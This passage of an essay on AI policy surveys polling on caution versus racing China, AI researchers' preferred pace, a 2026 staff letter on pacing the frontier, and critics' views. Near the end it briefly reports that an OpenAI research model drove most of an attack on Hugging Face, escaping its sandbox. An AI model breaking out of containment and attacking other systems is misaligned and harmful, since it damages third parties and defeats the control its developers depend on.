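A 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a group associated with the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, most directly tested how concern about China affects views on AI policy. The group asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, and then asked again. The second time, 33% wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible. The group calls this "a 14% increase", which probably means 14 percentage points, up from 19%. Half still preferred limits on development. The survey doesn't seem to have included a comparison group that answered twice without the warning, and some people may have guessed which answer the pollster wanted.

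More recent polls suggest that mentioning China reduces the majority for caution but doesn't reverse it. The Fox News question from December 2025 mentioned China in the option for faster development, and about 20% chose that option, much the same share as in polls that didn't mention China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) found that most of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them.

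When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about agreeing on safety standards with other countries, they supported the idea by 55% to 26%, compared with 65% to 19% for a formal safety review at home. Voters heard that opponents feared China would carry on without restrictions. But they also heard that foreign governments might gain influence over American companies, so concern about China may not explain the gap.

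Most Americans want their country to lead. Vigers and Lall report that 79% think it is important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, found a similar total of 77%, made up of 43% who called American leadership extremely or very important and 34% who called it somewhat important.

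Many people therefore want both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, reports that Americans want to slow AI down but also think the United States must develop it faster than China. These views are compatible if the United States has a comfortable lead, or if both countries slow down. But Pew found that only 12% of Americans think their country is ahead, while 36% think China is. When AP-NORC asked about each priority separately, about 8 in 10 respondents called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

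The effect of economic gains is harder to isolate. Most adults in the AP-NORC poll thought growing the economy was highly important, yet only 19% in Balara's poll put promoting innovation ahead of protecting the public. But "innovation" is vague, and none of these polls tests whether people would accept more risk in exchange for a definite benefit, such as a higher income or an earlier cancer treatment.

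People may also act differently as customers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. Someone who holds both views might vote for stricter rules and still buy from the developer with the best model. A poll majority in favor of caution is therefore weak evidence for Zuckerberg's view that the market will reward caution.

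### What AI researchers prefer

AI researchers were much more divided than the public when Grace and colleagues surveyed them in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading conferences or in leading journals. They chose the rate of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming any change would affect all projects equally. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

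That assumption removes the fear of falling behind, so the answers show what researchers would want under a common rule. Most didn't want to slow down. But about 70% also said society should prioritize AI safety research more, so many must have seen no conflict between more safety work and the same or greater speed.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and the survey was done before AI agents could do much research or break into other companies' systems. The same people might answer quite differently now.

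### The letter from AI companies' staff

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, staff at frontier developers released a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing the frontier.

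The letter is a request for the ability to slow down later, but some coverage, such as Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described it as a call to slow down now. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* praises this distinction as a way to win over people who weren't yet convinced that anyone needed to intervene. The distinction probably brought in many more signatures, but it also means we can't infer from a signature what pace someone prefers.

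The signatories worked at nearly a dozen firms. They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab, according to *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary). On 28 July akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. One copy of the letter lists 1,171 people, and the total had passed 1,300 by the time Klein asked Huang about the letter in September.

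The 1,171 signatories chose to sign, so they don't represent everyone who works at their companies. If 10,000 employees saw the letter, the signatories would be about 12% of them, and the other 88% could include people who disagreed, feared trouble at work or never got round to signing. A survey of randomly selected staff would have recorded the noes as well.

Signing the letter was also easier than it looks. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Employees who signed at those two companies were mostly agreeing with their bosses. The letter is better evidence of what these companies' leaders were willing to say in public than of a staff revolt.

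The letter is still useful testimony about the competitive tradeoff, because Pachocki and Amodei help decide how fast their companies move and both signed its claim about competitive pressure. But they also benefit if outsiders blame competition instead of the companies' leaders.

### What a debate about speed leaves out

Some critics think the argument over speed has displaced better questions. No study seems to have measured how much of the AI safety debate is about speed, so the claim that speed dominates it is an impression drawn from commentary.

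In March 2023, days after the Future of Life Institute's letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, published a reply. They rejected the idea of a fixed path "where our only choice is how fast to run". They wanted companies to disclose what they train their models on, and the people most exposed to AI's harms to have a say in the rules. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue more broadly in *Power and Progress* (2023) that those with power choose the direction of technology as well as its pace, and can build machines that either replace workers or make them more useful.

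Two developers can move at the same speed but differ in safety. Suppose each releases an agent every six months, but one lets its agent spend money and use the internet freely, while the other makes its agent ask a person first. The first agent can do far more damage.

Supporters of pacing can reply that institutions need time to settle these matters. This is a good reply as long as people outside the leading companies get to use that time. If those companies set the pace and write the standards, slower development leaves the same people in charge.

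Polls partly support the critics, because Americans agree much more about caution than about who should enforce it. Vigers and Lall report that 72% want independent experts to test AI systems, while 37% want each company to do it. In the Fox News poll from December, voters were split over whether the main overseer should be the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) or Congress (24%).

Gebru and her colleagues also argued that fear of future AI distracts from harm people already suffer. Some of that harm has little to do with how soon the next model arrives. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text to help make ChatGPT safer. A six-month pause wouldn't have raised their pay, and slowing frontier development wouldn't stop an employer from using a biased hiring program it already owns or a fraudster from cloning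 a voice with existing tools.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The ranking was similar in the October 2026 poll, where 65% saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs and 54% of it increasing inequality, compared with 33% for human extinction.

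This is good evidence that most people can worry about two things at once, but it doesn't show that governments and foundations can work on both, since legislative committees have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The White House Accord slightly supports the critics, because its controls mostly concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but the states' lawsuits against OpenAI also cover harm to children.

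Critics also complain that people talk about the race as if nobody had chosen it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China to win military partnerships, export controls and lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, says that industry and national security figures use the race to resist rules on competition and privacy.

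The critics are right that companies and governments chose to race, but a race that people started on purpose can still be hard to leave. If one developer admits that its plans were voluntary, its rivals can still go ahead with theirs, and the US government can't decide for China's. People in the industry also draw opposite conclusions from competition. The investor Marc Andreessen cited the danger of China winning when he argued against AI safety regulation, while Amodei cites the pressure from rivals as a reason for new laws.

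In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations sometimes decide whether firms race. If the same is true in practice, both sides have a point, and companies and politicians who repeatedly say that a rival will never slow down may make that rival less likely to do so.

### Where someone has to show that AI is safe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, question whether the speed of frontier development matters as much as either side assumes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is especially slow in fields such as medicine, because a hospital needs evidence that a tool is safe for its own patients, which a high score on a general test doesn't provide.

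One of their examples is a program that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported good accuracy, but when outside researchers tested the program on real patients, it missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases and raised many false alarms.

This moves much of the safety question from the developer to the user. Suppose a developer tests a model for six months, and a hospital then needs three years to build a tool with it and show that the tool works. Two more months of testing by the developer would lengthen the whole process by about 5%, so patients would lose little from the delay. The developer could lose a lot, because a rival might win the hospital's contract in those two months.

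Narayanan and Kapoor are also less worried about a race to the bottom. They point out that Waymo, a careful self-driving car company, has done better than rivals with worse safety records. They would rather regulators deal with races sector by sector than restrict AI development in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker for harm that doesn't depend on adoption. No customer had adopted the research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. They could reasonably answer that OpenAI needed better containment, which is ordinary computer security, and that slowing down alone wouldn't have fixed its sandbox. But OpenAI needed time for that work and stopped some of its research to get it.

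People can also use AI for high-stakes purposes without any institution's approval. A hospital may spend years checking a diagnostic tool while its patients ask ChatGPT about their symptoms at home. A software company can likewise adopt a coding agent in an afternoon. Frontier developers face even fewer obstacles when they use their own models to build the next ones, because the company that wants the speed also decides whether the model is safe enough to use.
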